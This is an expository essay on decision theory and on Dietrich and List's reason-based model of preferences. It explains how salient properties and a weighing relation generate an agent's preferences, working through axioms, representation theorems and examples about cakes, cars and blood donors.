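# Reason-based preferences and basic desires: how valued properties determine what an agent wants

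## Preferences, propositions and the question of where desirability comes from

Decision theory is the formal study of which choices make sense given what an agent believes and wants. To represent what the agent wants, theorists nearly always start with the agent's preferences, a ranking of the ways things could turn out, and take that ranking as given. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, object that this turns preferences into an inexplicable part of an agent's identity. They instead derive the ranking from properties. An agent prefers one thing to another because of features the two things have, and the ranking changes when different features come to matter. Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, works on a related problem, measuring how desirable it would be for a claim to be true and studying how a change in some of an agent's desires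 spreads to the others. Both projects build on the standard formal framework of decision theory.

### Preference orders and utility

An agent ranks alternatives, which are mutually exclusive, fully described possibilities such as outcomes or whole possible worlds. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when it wants x at least as much as y. The preference is strict if y ≽ x does not also hold, and the agent is indifferent if it does. Decision theorists usually want the relation to be complete, so that for any x and y the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, and transitive, so that x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a preference order, which ranks the alternatives from best to worst, with ties allowed.

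Transitivity is easier to defend than completeness. Someone who strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no best drink among the three. Completeness is more demanding, since few people could rank every film a streaming service carries, and that does not seem irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill the gaps in its ranking without violating any other condition of rationality.

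A utility function assigns numbers that match the agent's ranking, so that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y. When the agent is certain what each choice will bring, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same ranking as 100, 2, 1. Under uncertainty, the distances between utilities matter as well as their order. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives the case of a traveller with an appointment to keep. Walking gets her there a little late, which she values at −1 whatever the traffic. The bus is worth 1 to her if traffic is light and −2 if it is heavy. At even odds the expected utility of the bus, each value multiplied by its probability and the results added, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she should take it. Once the probability of heavy traffic passes two-thirds, she should walk. If the bus in light traffic were worth only −0.5 to her, she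 would rank the outcomes the same way, but at even odds the expected utility of the bus would be −1.25 and she should walk.

### From Savage's acts to Jeffrey's propositions

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this way of describing decisions its standard form in the 1950s. States are the features of the world that the agent does not control, such as the traffic. Consequences are whatever the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. The agent's beliefs about states and desires about consequences together determine the value of an act.

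Bradley argues that real decisions rarely meet all the conditions this division requires. Each state must determine exactly which consequence an act will have, the act must not change the probabilities of the states, and a consequence must have the same value whichever act produces it and whichever state it occurs in. For example, someone deciding whether to buy health insurance might describe the consequences as amounts of income and the states as good or poor health. A given income may be worth more to her when she is ill, because she has to pay for help, or less, because illness makes what she could buy less enjoyable. A finer description that includes her health in the consequences would fix this problem but create another, because states and consequences would then overlap, and Savage requires them to be logically independent. The insurance may also make her less careful of her health,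 which would change the probabilities of the states.

Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave up the division. In their theory belief and desire attach to the same objects, propositions, where a proposition is a claim that is true of some alternatives and false of the others. That it will rain is a state for a farmer and, in Bradley's example, a consequence for a shaman with a rain dance; for Jeffrey and Bolker it is one proposition, with a probability and a desirability for each of them. An action is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. (Jeffrey weighs what an action may bring about by its probability conditional on the action, which causal decision theorists dispute.)

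The desirability V(A) is a number for how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. Most propositions are complex: they leave open which alternative obtains, so their desirability has to reflect the various ways in which they could come true. Jeffrey's averaging rule fixes how. If A and B are incompatible, and at least one of them has positive probability, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

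Suppose an applicant is waiting to hear from a university. She gives probability 0.1 to a place with a scholarship, 0.3 to a place without one and 0.6 to a rejection, and the desirabilities of the three are 12, 4 and −4. The desirability of getting a place, with or without a scholarship, is then (0.1 × 12 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.4 = 6. It must lie between 4 and 12, and it is nearer to 4 because a place is more likely to come without a scholarship. If she learns that the university has funded more scholarships, and now gives each kind of place a probability of 0.2, the desirability of getting a place rises to (0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 4) / 0.4 = 8. Getting a place has become more desirable, although she values each kind of place the same as before.

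In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz extends the averaging to individual possible worlds. Each world w has a value V(w). If there are finitely many worlds, the desirability of any proposition A is the sum of V(w)P(w | A) over all of them, where P(w | A) is the probability of w given A. The probabilities and values of worlds therefore determine the desirability of every proposition.

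Jeffrey also set the desirability of a tautology, a claim that is true whatever happens, at zero, because nobody can be pleased or disappointed to learn it. The applicant's original numbers fit this convention: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0. After the news about scholarships the total is 0.8, so she must either subtract 0.8 from every desirability or let the tautology have a desirability of 0.8, and the ranking is the same either way. Schwarz treats this kind of choice as a matter of scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and advises against drawing any substantive conclusions from it.

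### Fundamental and derived preferences

The applicant's change of heart was a change in her information. A lottery makes the same point more starkly. Someone holds out two tickets, one in each hand, and lets you choose. You have no reason to favour either, so you are indifferent. Then you learn that the ticket in the left hand carries the winning number, and you strictly prefer it. Your preference between the tickets has changed, but you wanted a winning ticket all along. The preference for the left-hand ticket is derived: it rests on another preference, for winning over losing, together with a belief about which ticket wins. A fundamental preference does not rest on other preferences in this way. (The preference for winning is probably derived too, from a preference for having more money, and that one perhaps from others.)

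Savage's framework builds in the distinction between basic and derived preferences. It derives preferences among acts from the utilities of consequences, which do not change when the agent learns about the states. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a single function V assigns values to all propositions, and the theory does not specify which of these values determine the others. One can treat the values of possible worlds as basic, as Schwarz's formula does, or choose some smaller set of desires.

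A fundamental preference, one that rests on no other preference, can still change in response to information. Imagine a sociable man who hears that a close friend has died and afterwards no longer cares for company. The news ended a fundamental preference without giving him a new view of how to get something he already wanted, since parties were never a means to his friend's survival. When Bradley doubts that people have intrinsic preferences, he means preferences that nothing they could learn would change. One can share that doubt and still hold that some preferences are fundamental.

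We also can't tell from a ranking which preferences are fundamental. Suppose one believer prefers doing good because she prefers to obey God and thinks that God commands the good, while another obeys God because she prefers to do good and thinks that God's commands are the best guide to it. They may rank every alternative the same way, but the difference in their reasons would show if either of them lost her faith.

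### What coherence leaves open

Bradley says explicitly that rationality in this sense requires only consistency. He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational because he has no reason to discount those pains. Bradley thinks the man may well be mistaken, but is inconsistent only if he himself accepts that pain on a Tuesday should matter as much as pain on any other day. Otherwise, he is like someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry simply because it is chocolate.

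The averaging rule is just as permissive. If we reverse the sign of every number in the applicant's case, she dreads a scholarship (−12) and would welcome a rejection (4). Getting a place now has a desirability of −6, the rule still holds throughout, and the tautology is still at zero. The rule fixes the desirability of the whole given the desirabilities of the parts, but it doesn't explain why a scholarship should be worth 12 rather than −12.

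John Broome takes this further. He argues that consistency cannot constrain an agent at all unless there is some limit on which differences between prospects can justify a difference in attitude. The drinker with circular preferences can say that tea chosen over coffee is a different alternative from tea turned down for water, and her preferences are then no longer circular. If every difference is allowed to count, any apparent inconsistency can be removed this way. Bradley accepts that something has to rule such differences out, but he denies that rationality does it. He thinks the agent's own commitments, for example to treating people impartially, are enough. If he is right, even a condition as formal as transitivity cannot constrain an agent until we know which features of the alternatives matter to her, and a preference order does not contain that information.

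### Stable tastes

Many economists have stopped there and left the study of tastes to other disciplines. Stigler and Becker (1977) went further in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, both broadly defined.

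The proposal relies on a distinction between the goods people buy and the "commodities" they ultimately want, which households produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. Music appreciation is one such commodity. Listening builds skill, and a more skilled listener gets more appreciation from each hour, so the effective price of appreciation falls. An experienced listener therefore consumes more of it than a beginner, even though her taste for music has not changed.

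Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and enjoying it now runs down a stock of "euphoric capital", so that later euphoria takes more heroin to produce. Suppose a user at first gets 10 units of euphoria from 10 doses, but after some years needs two doses for each unit. If he cuts back only to 8 units, he needs 16 doses. He now uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes have not changed. This depends on his demand for euphoria being inelastic, meaning that he cuts back on it only a little when each unit takes more heroin. Stigler and Becker therefore treat inelastic demand as the cause of addiction, whereas the usual view treats it as the result. They also conclude that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will do little to reduce addicts' use and will mostly take their money.

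Stigler and Becker defend the assumption that tastes are fixed because it helps explain behaviour, but they do not claim to have proved it. They argue that a change in tastes can account for any behaviour, and that economists have used it as "a convenient crutch". This is strong advice on method. For example, they suggest that people buy new fashions for social distinction, which last year's clothes no longer provide, so fashions can change even if tastes do not.

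The claim that tastes are stable is much weaker as a claim about people. Being able to model some behaviour with stable tastes doesn't make that model right, because a model in which tastes change may fit the same purchases equally well. Choosing between them then requires other grounds. Heroin provides some, because the drug acts on the brain, and if preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if years of use left all the fundamental ones intact. Stigler and Becker give no reason to think that it does. The charge of arbitrariness also applies to their own account. They do explain how an economist could estimate the elasticity of demand independently, from responses to changes in price, but a stock of euphoric capital is no easier to observe than a change in taste.

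Later work has tended to allow fundamental preferences to change. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2008) compares three models. In the first, only the agent's information changes. In the second, prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, which is more general, fundamental desires can change as well. In *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), Dietrich and List argue that a model in which preferences change only through learning is elegant but leaves out changes caused by experience and psychological shifts.

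One part of Stigler and Becker's picture survives these objections, namely that people want goods for the sake of something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Kelvin Lancaster brought this idea into consumer theory in 1966 by making preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics. Among philosophers, Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished in 1963 between extrinsic preferences, which an agent holds for reasons, and intrinsic ones, which an agent holds without reasons. Philip Pettit discussed in 1991 how preferences depend on the properties of the alternatives.

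Dietrich and List name all three as forerunners. Like Stigler and Becker, they hold something constant, but in their model it is the weighing relation, a ranking of combinations of properties. The properties to which the agent responds may vary from one occasion to the next. A person recovering from gallstones may start to choose her food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich, even if she has learned nothing new about any dish.

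## How salient properties produce preferences in Dietrich and List's model

Dietrich and List's model has four parts: the alternatives, their properties, the properties the agent responds to at the time, and the weighing relation.

The set X contains the alternatives, which together cover every possibility in the model. The model does not yet include uncertainty. A property is a feature that each alternative either has or lacks, such as being vegetarian, so it divides X in two. To represent quantities, Dietrich and List treat different amounts as separate properties, such as "player 1 gets 2" and "player 1 gets 3" in their example of a game for money.

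The motivational state M is the set of properties that are salient for the agent, meaning those her preferences respond to. A car buyer may respond to whether a car is cheap, safe and environmentally friendly but not to whether it will impress the neighbours, even if she knows that it will. Dietrich and List do not define salience further and leave it to psychology to find out which properties are salient when. M can include properties that no single alternative could combine. Someone looking for a home can respond both to the city-centre location of one flat and to the remote country location of another, and then has to weigh the two.

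Some sets of properties may be psychologically impossible as motivational states. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's 1970 comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States, which suggested that attention to money can make people lose sight of the good they do to others. For a donor affected in this way, payment and benefit to others are never salient together. Other properties may be salient only together with certain others.

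The model assigns the agent a preference order for every possible state M, but she holds only one of these orders at a time. The others describe how she would rank the alternatives if different properties were salient, and she need not be aware of them. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (*Noûs*, 2013), Dietrich and List describe a policy maker who responds only to whether a policy keeps oil cheap. He may prefer invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy. If he also comes to respond to whether a policy leads to war, he may prefer the investment.

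So far nothing connects the orders in the family. The weighing relation, the fixed ranking of combinations of properties, does this. A combination is any set of properties that some alternative has together. Write M(x) for the set of salient properties that x has. The agent's preferences are property-based if there is a weighing relation ≥ such that, for every possible state M and all alternatives x and y,

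x ≽ y in state M exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y).

To work out an agent's preference between alternatives, one takes all the properties of each alternative, removes those that are not salient, and checks where the remaining combinations fall in the ranking of property combinations.

### Four cakes

Dietrich and List illustrate the rule with an agent who has to choose between four cakes. Only two properties can be salient for her, being sweet (S) and being healthy (H), and each of the four cakes has a different combination of them. Any set of the two can be her motivational state: both, either one alone, or neither. Her weighing relation is

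{S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅,

where ∅ is the empty combination, with no salient properties at all. The table gives what remains of each cake's description in each state, and the order that results.

| Motivational state | Sweet, healthy | Not sweet, healthy | Sweet, unhealthy | Not sweet, unhealthy | Preference order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {S, H} | {S, H} | {H} | {S} | ∅ | From left to right, with no ties |
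| {S} | {S} | ∅ | {S} | ∅ | Both sweet cakes above both others |
| {H} | {H} | {H} | ∅ | ∅ | Both healthy cakes above both others |
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | All four tied |

Of the two cakes in the middle, one is healthy but not sweet and the other is sweet but unhealthy. When both properties are salient, the agent prefers the healthy cake, because {H} ranks above {S}. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet cake, because she is comparing {S} with ∅. When only health is salient, she prefers the healthy cake again, and when neither property is salient, she doesn't mind which she gets. Her preferences could change in these ways even if she knew everything about both cakes the whole time.

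In state {S} she is also indifferent between the two sweet cakes, although one of them is healthy and her weighing relation ranks {S, H} above {S}. Health isn't salient in this state, so each cake's set of salient properties is {S}.

### Two axioms

In the cakes example, one ranking of four combinations of properties replaces four separate orders of the cakes. This would show little if Dietrich and List had just picked orders that fit together, so they ask what conditions a family of preference orders must meet for a single weighing relation to generate every order in it. Their answer is a pair of axioms.

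*Axiom 1.* If x and y have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them. In symbols, if M(x) = M(y), then x ~ y in state M.

*Axiom 2.* Suppose more properties become salient, expanding M to M′, and neither x nor y has any of the new properties. Then the agent's preference between x and y does not change: x ≽ y in M′ exactly when x ≽ y in M.

Axiom 1 produces the ties in the table. Axiom 2 implies that if the agent prefers the sweet unhealthy cake to the unsweetened unhealthy one when only sweetness is salient, she must still prefer it once health is salient too, since neither cake is healthy. The axiom leaves open whether her preference between the two healthy cakes changes. She may prefer sweet cakes when only sweetness is salient, but want her healthy cakes unsweetened once health is salient too. Dietrich and List allow for this on purpose, because a property's contribution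 may depend on the properties that accompany it.

The four cakes illustrate how much the axioms rule out. There are 75 ways to rank four things if ties are allowed, so there are 75⁴ ways, more than 31 million, to assign a ranking of the cakes to each of the four states. Axiom 1 cuts this to 675. All the cakes must tie in state ∅, and only three orders remain in state {S}: the sweet cakes above the others, below them, or level with them. Three likewise remain in state {H}, and all 75 remain in state {S, H}. Under Axiom 2, the order in {S, H} determines the orders in {S} and {H}, which leaves 75 families, the same as the number of ways to rank the four combinations of properties.

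Axiom 1 is hard to fault if salient properties are the ones the agent notices or uses in comparing things. Axiom 2 is easier to doubt, and Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample. A man prefers dinner at McDonald's to dinner at an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. Then it becomes salient to him whether Bordeaux comes with the meal. This puts him in a more refined frame of mind about food, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so by Axiom 2 his preference should not have changed. Dietrich and List reply that the sophistication of the food has also become salient, and the vegan restaurant has that property.

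The reply is plausible in this case, but a determined defender of the axiom could give it to any counterexample. Whenever a preference changes, one alternative has some property that the other lacks, and the defender can claim that this property has just become salient. Whether this is a problem depends on what the axioms are for. Dietrich and List described two possibilities in *A model of non-informational preference change*, which used earlier versions of the axioms. If we have independent evidence of what is salient, for instance from how the agent perceives or imagines the alternatives, then the axioms are psychological claims that could turn out false. Without such evidence, they are constraints on how to describe the agent, and a strict preference between two alternatives with the same supposedly salient properties means only that the modeller has listed the wrong properties. On the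 second reading, the man's change of mind doesn't count against Axiom 2, but nobody could have used the axiom to predict what he would do.

How much Axiom 2 rules out also depends on which properties are listed. Suppose we add being non-sweet (N) and being unhealthy (U), and each property is salient whenever its opposite is. Every cake has one property from each pair, so whenever a pair becomes salient, every cake has one of the newly salient properties and Axiom 2 never applies. Suppose also that an agent prefers sweet cakes when sweetness is all that matters to her, but prefers non-sweet ones, healthy or not, when health matters too. Axiom 2 would exclude her if only S and H were listed, but with all four properties, a single weighing relation fits her preferences: {S} > {N}, but {N, H} > {S, H} and {N, U} > {S, U}.

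Any agent who satisfies Axiom 1 will now fit some weighing relation, since no combination containing a property occurs in more than one state. The claim that a stable ranking lies behind her changing preferences would no longer exclude anything. Listing S without N therefore makes the substantive assumption that the agent responds to sweetness and gives no weight to its mere absence.

### From the axioms to a single weighing relation

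For two properties we could count the possible families. The general result is a representation theorem, which shows that preferences satisfying certain conditions always have a certain form. It requires the set of possible motivational states to be closed under intersection: if M₁ and M₂ are possible states, so is the set of properties they share. Given this condition, Dietrich and List prove that the agent's preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if they are property-based, meaning that one weighing relation generates all of them.

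One direction of the proof shows that both axioms hold if a weighing relation generates the preferences. The agent is indifferent between any alternative and itself, so every combination of properties ties with itself. Two alternatives with the same salient properties must therefore tie, as Axiom 1 requires. Axiom 2 holds because adding properties that neither alternative has to the salient set leaves both combinations unchanged.

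In the other direction we have only the preferences and must construct the weighing relation from them. To compare a combination C with a combination D, look for a state M and two alternatives x and y such that M(x) is C and M(y) is D. Then rank C at least as high as D if the agent weakly prefers x to y in that state. The difficulty is that C and D may also come up in another state M′, as the salient properties of two other alternatives x′ and y′, and the agent's preference there might go the other way. Three steps show that it cannot:

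1. Go from M to the state that contains only the properties M and M′ have in common. Every property in C and D belongs to both states, so C and D survive intact. The properties that drop out are ones that neither x nor y has. By Axiom 2, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same.
2. Go from M′ to this same shared state. The argument is the same, so her preference between x′ and y′ does not change either.
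3. In the shared state, the salient properties of x and x′ are exactly those in C, and the salient properties of y and y′ are exactly those in D. By Axiom 1 she is indifferent between x and x′, and between y and y′. Because her preferences are transitive, she must rank x and y the same way as x′ and y′.

In the cake example, we can compare {S} with ∅ by looking at the two unhealthy cakes in state {S, H} or the two healthy cakes in state {S}. Moving from {S, H} to {S} doesn't change the agent's preference between the unhealthy cakes, because neither is healthy. In state {S}, she treats the two sweet cakes alike and the two non-sweet cakes alike, so her preference between the healthy cakes is the same as her preference between the unhealthy ones. Both comparisons must therefore give the same result.

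### Why the possible states must be closed under intersection

The proof requires that the agent could be in the shared state. Dietrich and List give an example where this isn't so and the theorem fails. There are three properties, P, Q and R, and three alternatives. Alternative a has P and Q, b has P and R, and c has none. The only possible motivational states are {P, Q}, {P, R} and {P, Q, R}.

| Motivational state | Salient properties of a | Salient properties of b | Salient properties of c | Preference order |
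|---|---|---|---|---|
| {P, Q} | {P, Q} | {P} | ∅ | b ≻ a ~ c |
| {P, R} | {P} | {P, R} | ∅ | b ~ c ≻ a |
| {P, Q, R} | {P, Q} | {P, R} | ∅ | a ~ b ~ c |

These preferences satisfy both axioms. No two alternatives ever have the same salient properties, so Axiom 1 holds trivially. Adding R to {P, Q} leaves a and c, the only pair without R, tied as before. Adding Q to {P, R} likewise leaves b and c, the only pair without Q, tied as before.

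Yet no weighing relation can generate these preferences. In state {P, Q} the agent prefers b to c, so {P} must rank above ∅. In state {P, R} she prefers c to a, so ∅ must rank above {P}.

If {P} were also a possible state, the axioms would exclude this agent. By Axiom 2, she would still have to prefer b to c in {P}, because neither has Q, and c to a, because neither has R. But by Axiom 1 she would have to be indifferent between a and b, because both have P, the only salient property in that state. She cannot meet all three requirements. Her preferences in the other states conflict only through what they imply about {P}, so the axioms allow them when {P} is not a possible state.

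A donor for whom payment crowds out the good of others can satisfy the condition, because the states in which only payment is salient, only benefit to others is salient, or nothing is salient form a closed set. An upper limit on how many properties can be salient at once is also compatible with the condition, since the overlap of two states is never larger than either of them. The condition can fail when a property is salient only alongside another property, but any of several will do. Suppose a shopper thinks about packaging only when she is also thinking about price or waste. The overlap between thinking about packaging and price and thinking about packaging and waste is packaging alone, which is not a possible state for her.

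Dietrich and List call closure under intersection necessary for the theorem. The example supports a slightly weaker claim, that the condition cannot be dropped without a replacement. In some sets of states that are not closed, no two different combinations are compared in more than one state, so the preferences cannot conflict.

### How far preferences fix the ranking

The weighing relation that the theorem delivers is, in Dietrich and List's phrase, "essentially unique". Say that two combinations meet in a state if one alternative's salient properties in that state are exactly the first combination and another's are exactly the second. Two weighing relations generate the same preferences if and only if they agree about every pair of combinations that meet in some possible state. About any other pair they can differ freely. (The theorem does not guarantee that the weighing relation is transitive,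 even though all the preference orders are.)

For the four cakes, the weighing relation is unique without qualification, because the agent compares all four combinations of properties in state {S, H}, where both properties are salient. Her ranking of the cakes in that state is also her ranking of the combinations, so someone who knew that ranking could work out her preferences in the other three states.

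If we remove the state {S, H}, sweetness and health can each be salient, but never at the same time. The remaining states are still closed under intersection, and the theorem still applies. But {S} and {H} are now each compared only with ∅, so an agent whose weighing relation ranks {H} above {S} has the same preferences in every possible state as one whose relation ranks {S} above {H}. Similarly, if payment and the good of others are never salient together for a blood donor, we can't tell from her preferences which weighs more with her.

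### Reasons and properties

In the *Noûs* paper, M is a set of "motivating reasons" instead of salient properties. A motivating reason is a proposition that may affect the agent's preferences towards the alternatives it is true of. If someone craving coffee goes to a café, one of her motivating reasons is that the café has coffee. A motivating reason need not be a good one, and an agent may be unmoved by good reasons. For example, the danger of reckless driving is a reason against it even if the driver doesn't care.

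The formal structure is the same in both papers. In the *Noûs* paper, a proposition is the set of alternatives of which it is true, and Dietrich and List treat the choice between the terms "proposition" and "property" as merely conventional. In the game-theory paper, a property is a label that picks out a set of alternatives, and two labels can pick out the same set. Suppose that the candidates in an election who are at least 50 years old are exactly those with at least 25 years of political experience. A voter could prefer these candidates when experience is salient to her, but prefer the other candidates when age is salient. If properties were sets of alternatives, being at least 50 and having at least 25 years of experience would be the same property, and the model could not describe her preferences. Labels matter most for framing effects, where people change their choices because someone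 has redescribed the same options. The *Noûs* theorem also holds if propositions are sentences, so it can allow for the same distinction.

It is less clear that salient properties count as reasons. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, sees the model as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool in applied decision analysis that evaluates alternatives as lists of attributes. Dietrich and List extend it by letting the list of relevant attributes vary. Schwarz accepts this as a model of preferences, but he points out that a property could play the role of a salient property in the model without being anyone's reason. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup is salient predicts your preference correctly.

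Including more alternatives partly answers this objection. If coffee in a blue cup and tea in a red cup are also in X, then a model with only colour in M implies, by Axiom 1, that you are indifferent between coffee and tea in cups of the same colour, which you are not. The objection still applies when two properties always occur together among the alternatives. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could avoid it by stipulating that a property is salient only if it is a reason for the agent's preferences. But then the model presupposes the notion of a reason and can't explain it.

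The model also leaves out some reasons. Suppose you are carrying an umbrella because it is raining. It is raining in both alternatives when they are fully described, but in one you have an umbrella and stay dry, and in the other you have your hands free and get wet. You prefer the first because you stay dry. The rain matters because it links carrying an umbrella with staying dry, and unless you want rain for its own sake, it doesn't belong among the properties you weigh. Schwarz concludes that Dietrich and List model only the reasons that belong to an agent's system of values, not her reasons for thinking that an action will promote those values. This seems right, and it fits their stated aim of explaining fundamental preferences over fully described alternatives.

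### Judgements or dispositions

The theorem establishes that a weighing relation exists, but not what it is. Dietrich and List offer two interpretations. On the cognitivist interpretation, ranking one combination of properties, C, at least as high as another, D, means judging that C is at least as good as D. For example, an agent may judge that having enough food and being healthy is better than having neither. On the non-cognitivist interpretation, ranking C at least as high as D means being disposed to prefer an alternative with the properties in C to one with the properties in D when all of those properties are salient. Neither interpretation requires the agent to be able to find her weighing relation by introspection.

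Philosophers and economists have a similar disagreement about preferences themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a kind of judgement that explains what people are disposed to choose, while a view popular among economists is that preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. A position on preferences does not settle the question about the weighing relation, because one can think that preferences are real mental attitudes and still regard the weighing relation as only a disposition to form them.

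The cognitivist interpretation commits one to more. The agent must judge combinations of properties even when some of those properties do not motivate her. In state {S} she takes the unhealthy sweet cake as readily as the healthy one, while still judging that sweet and healthy is the better combination. People often do know that something is good without being moved by it at the time. The cognitivist also has to say what, if anything, makes such judgements true. Dietrich and List leave open whether the relevant facts about goodness would be the same for everyone or vary from agent to agent. But the cognitivist can say that two people with different weighing relations disagree about something, and that one of them may be mistaken.

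If the weighing relation is a disposition, we need to assume only the pattern of preferences across motivational states, but the relation also explains less. We learn little about why the agent prefers the healthy cake if we are told only that she is disposed to prefer healthy cakes when health is salient. A change in her motivational state M can still explain why she wanted the sweet cake yesterday and the healthy one today.

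The two interpretations differ most clearly over properties that are never salient together. If payment and the good of others are never salient together for a blood donor, then on the dispositional interpretation she has no disposition to prefer one to the other when both are salient, so there is no fact about how she weighs them. A cognitivist can hold that she may well have a view on the matter, although none of her preferences between alternatives would reveal it.

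Dietrich and List also show how to treat the weighing relation as a preference. The agent perceives the alternatives differently from how the modeller describes them, in a way that depends on the context, and her stable preferences are over the alternatives as she perceives them. Someone who perceives a caffè latte and a flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them. Once she perceives them as different, she may prefer one, although her underlying preferences haven't changed. If we take the perceived version of x to be M(x), the set of its salient properties, we recover exactly the rule with which the model began. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), Dietrich and List adopt this terminology and give the agent a "fundamental preference relation" over bundles of properties.

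This should appeal to economists who, like Stigler and Becker, want to keep tastes stable, but they would have to accept that the agent's alternatives may differ from the ones in their model. Both descriptions yield the same preferences over the modeller's alternatives in every context, so the agent's choices among those alternatives cannot show which description is right. Dietrich and List suggest that we may need psychology to decide between them.

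## How reasons are weighed together

An agent's weighing relation can be intransitive even if every preference order it generates is transitive. Dietrich and List give the example of a buyer choosing among three cars. The Hummer is fast (F) and big (B) but not environmentally friendly (E). The Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly but not big, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly but not fast. Any set of these properties can be salient for her.

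| Salient properties | Preference order |
|---|---|
| F and B | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| B and E | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle |
| F and E | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |
| F only | Hummer ~ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| B only | Hummer ~ Hybrid ≻ Beetle |
| E only | Beetle ~ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |
| All three, or none | Hummer ~ Beetle ~ Hybrid |

Each row is transitive, and the family satisfies both axioms. Axiom 2 never applies, because no two cars lack the same property. Some weighing relation must therefore generate these orders, and the first three rows show part of it. When F and B are salient, the Beetle's only salient property is F and the Hybrid's is B. The buyer prefers the Beetle, so {F} > {B}. When B and E are salient, she prefers the Hummer, which has only B, to the Beetle, which has only E, so {B} > {E}. When F and E are salient, she prefers the Hybrid, which has only E, to the Hummer, which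 has only F, so {E} > {F}, and the weighing relation is cyclic.

Her preferences never show this circle. She could compare the three single properties all at once only if all three were salient, but then every car would have two salient properties rather than one. Each comparison in the circle belongs to a different motivational state, and she is in only one state at a time. Her choices would still form a circle, however, if each pair of cars made salient just the properties that distinguish them.

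This buyer poses a problem for the cognitivist interpretation of the weighing relation, because she would have to judge speed better than size, size better than environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness better than speed. She is less of a problem if the relation only represents her dispositions, since the three never operate together.

### Adding cars to remove the cycle

Suppose the market also offers a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, an Eco-Prius that is only environmentally friendly and a Trabant that is none of these. When all three properties are salient, the buyer has to rank the Ferrari, the van and the Eco-Prius against one another.

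The axioms connect this order to her preferences among the first three cars. Neither the Ferrari nor the van is environmentally friendly, so by Axiom 2 she ranks them the same way whether or not E is salient. If only F and B are salient, the Ferrari ties with the Beetle and the van with the Hybrid, by Axiom 1. She prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid in that state, so she must prefer the Ferrari to the van. By the same reasoning, she must prefer the van to the Prius and the Prius to the Ferrari. These three preferences form a cycle, so an agent with transitive preferences over the seven cars can't have this weighing relation.

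The extra cars satisfy a condition that Dietrich and List call weak independence, which requires that for every consistent combination of possible reasons, some alternative has those and no others. A combination is consistent if some alternative has every property in it. The three original cars fail this condition because {F} is consistent, since the Hummer and the Beetle are both fast, but no car has only F. Weak independence doesn't require a car with all three properties, because none of these cars has all three and {F, B, E} is therefore not consistent. The condition also fails if one property entails another, as being scarlet entails being red.

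The second theorem in the *Noûs* paper is that, if the possible reasons are weakly independent, the agent's preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if a complete and transitive weighing relation generates them. Completeness is easier to establish than transitivity, since one can fill in any comparison that never arises.

The proof of transitivity is short if all the possible reasons can be salient together. In that full state, the agent's ranking of alternatives is transitive. We can therefore rank combinations of properties transitively by ranking each combination as she ranks the alternative that has exactly those properties. This ranking also gives her preference between x and y in a smaller state M. By Axiom 1, she is indifferent in M between x and the alternative that has exactly the properties in M(x), and the same holds for y. These two substitutes have no properties outside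 M, so by Axiom 2 she ranks them in M as she does in the full state.

The theorem requires any two possible states to fit inside some larger possible state, though not every reason has to be salient at once. A buyer with limited attention, who can keep only two of the three properties in mind, fails this condition. Even with all seven cars on the market, she never compares the Ferrari, the van and the Prius with F, B and E all salient, so her weighing relation can be circular again.

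### Separability

Axiom 2 covers new salient properties that neither alternative has. A stronger axiom also covers new properties that both have.

*Axiom 3.* If the set of salient properties expands from M to M′, and each new property belongs either to both x and y or to neither, then the agent's preference between x and y does not change.

An agent who likes her unhealthy cakes sweet and her healthy cakes unsweetened satisfies Axiom 2 but violates Axiom 3. When only sweetness is salient, she must rank the two healthy cakes the same way as the two unhealthy ones. Axiom 3 requires her to keep both preferences when health is also salient, but she reverses one of them. Of the 75 families of preferences over the four cakes that satisfy the first two axioms, only 17 satisfy Axiom 3.

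Dietrich and List prove in the game-theory paper that Axioms 1 and 3 together characterise agents with a separable weighing relation. A weighing relation is separable if adding the same further properties to two combinations does not change their ranking. In symbols, C ≥ D exactly when C ∪ T ≥ D ∪ T, for any set T of properties that are in neither C nor D and are consistent with each.

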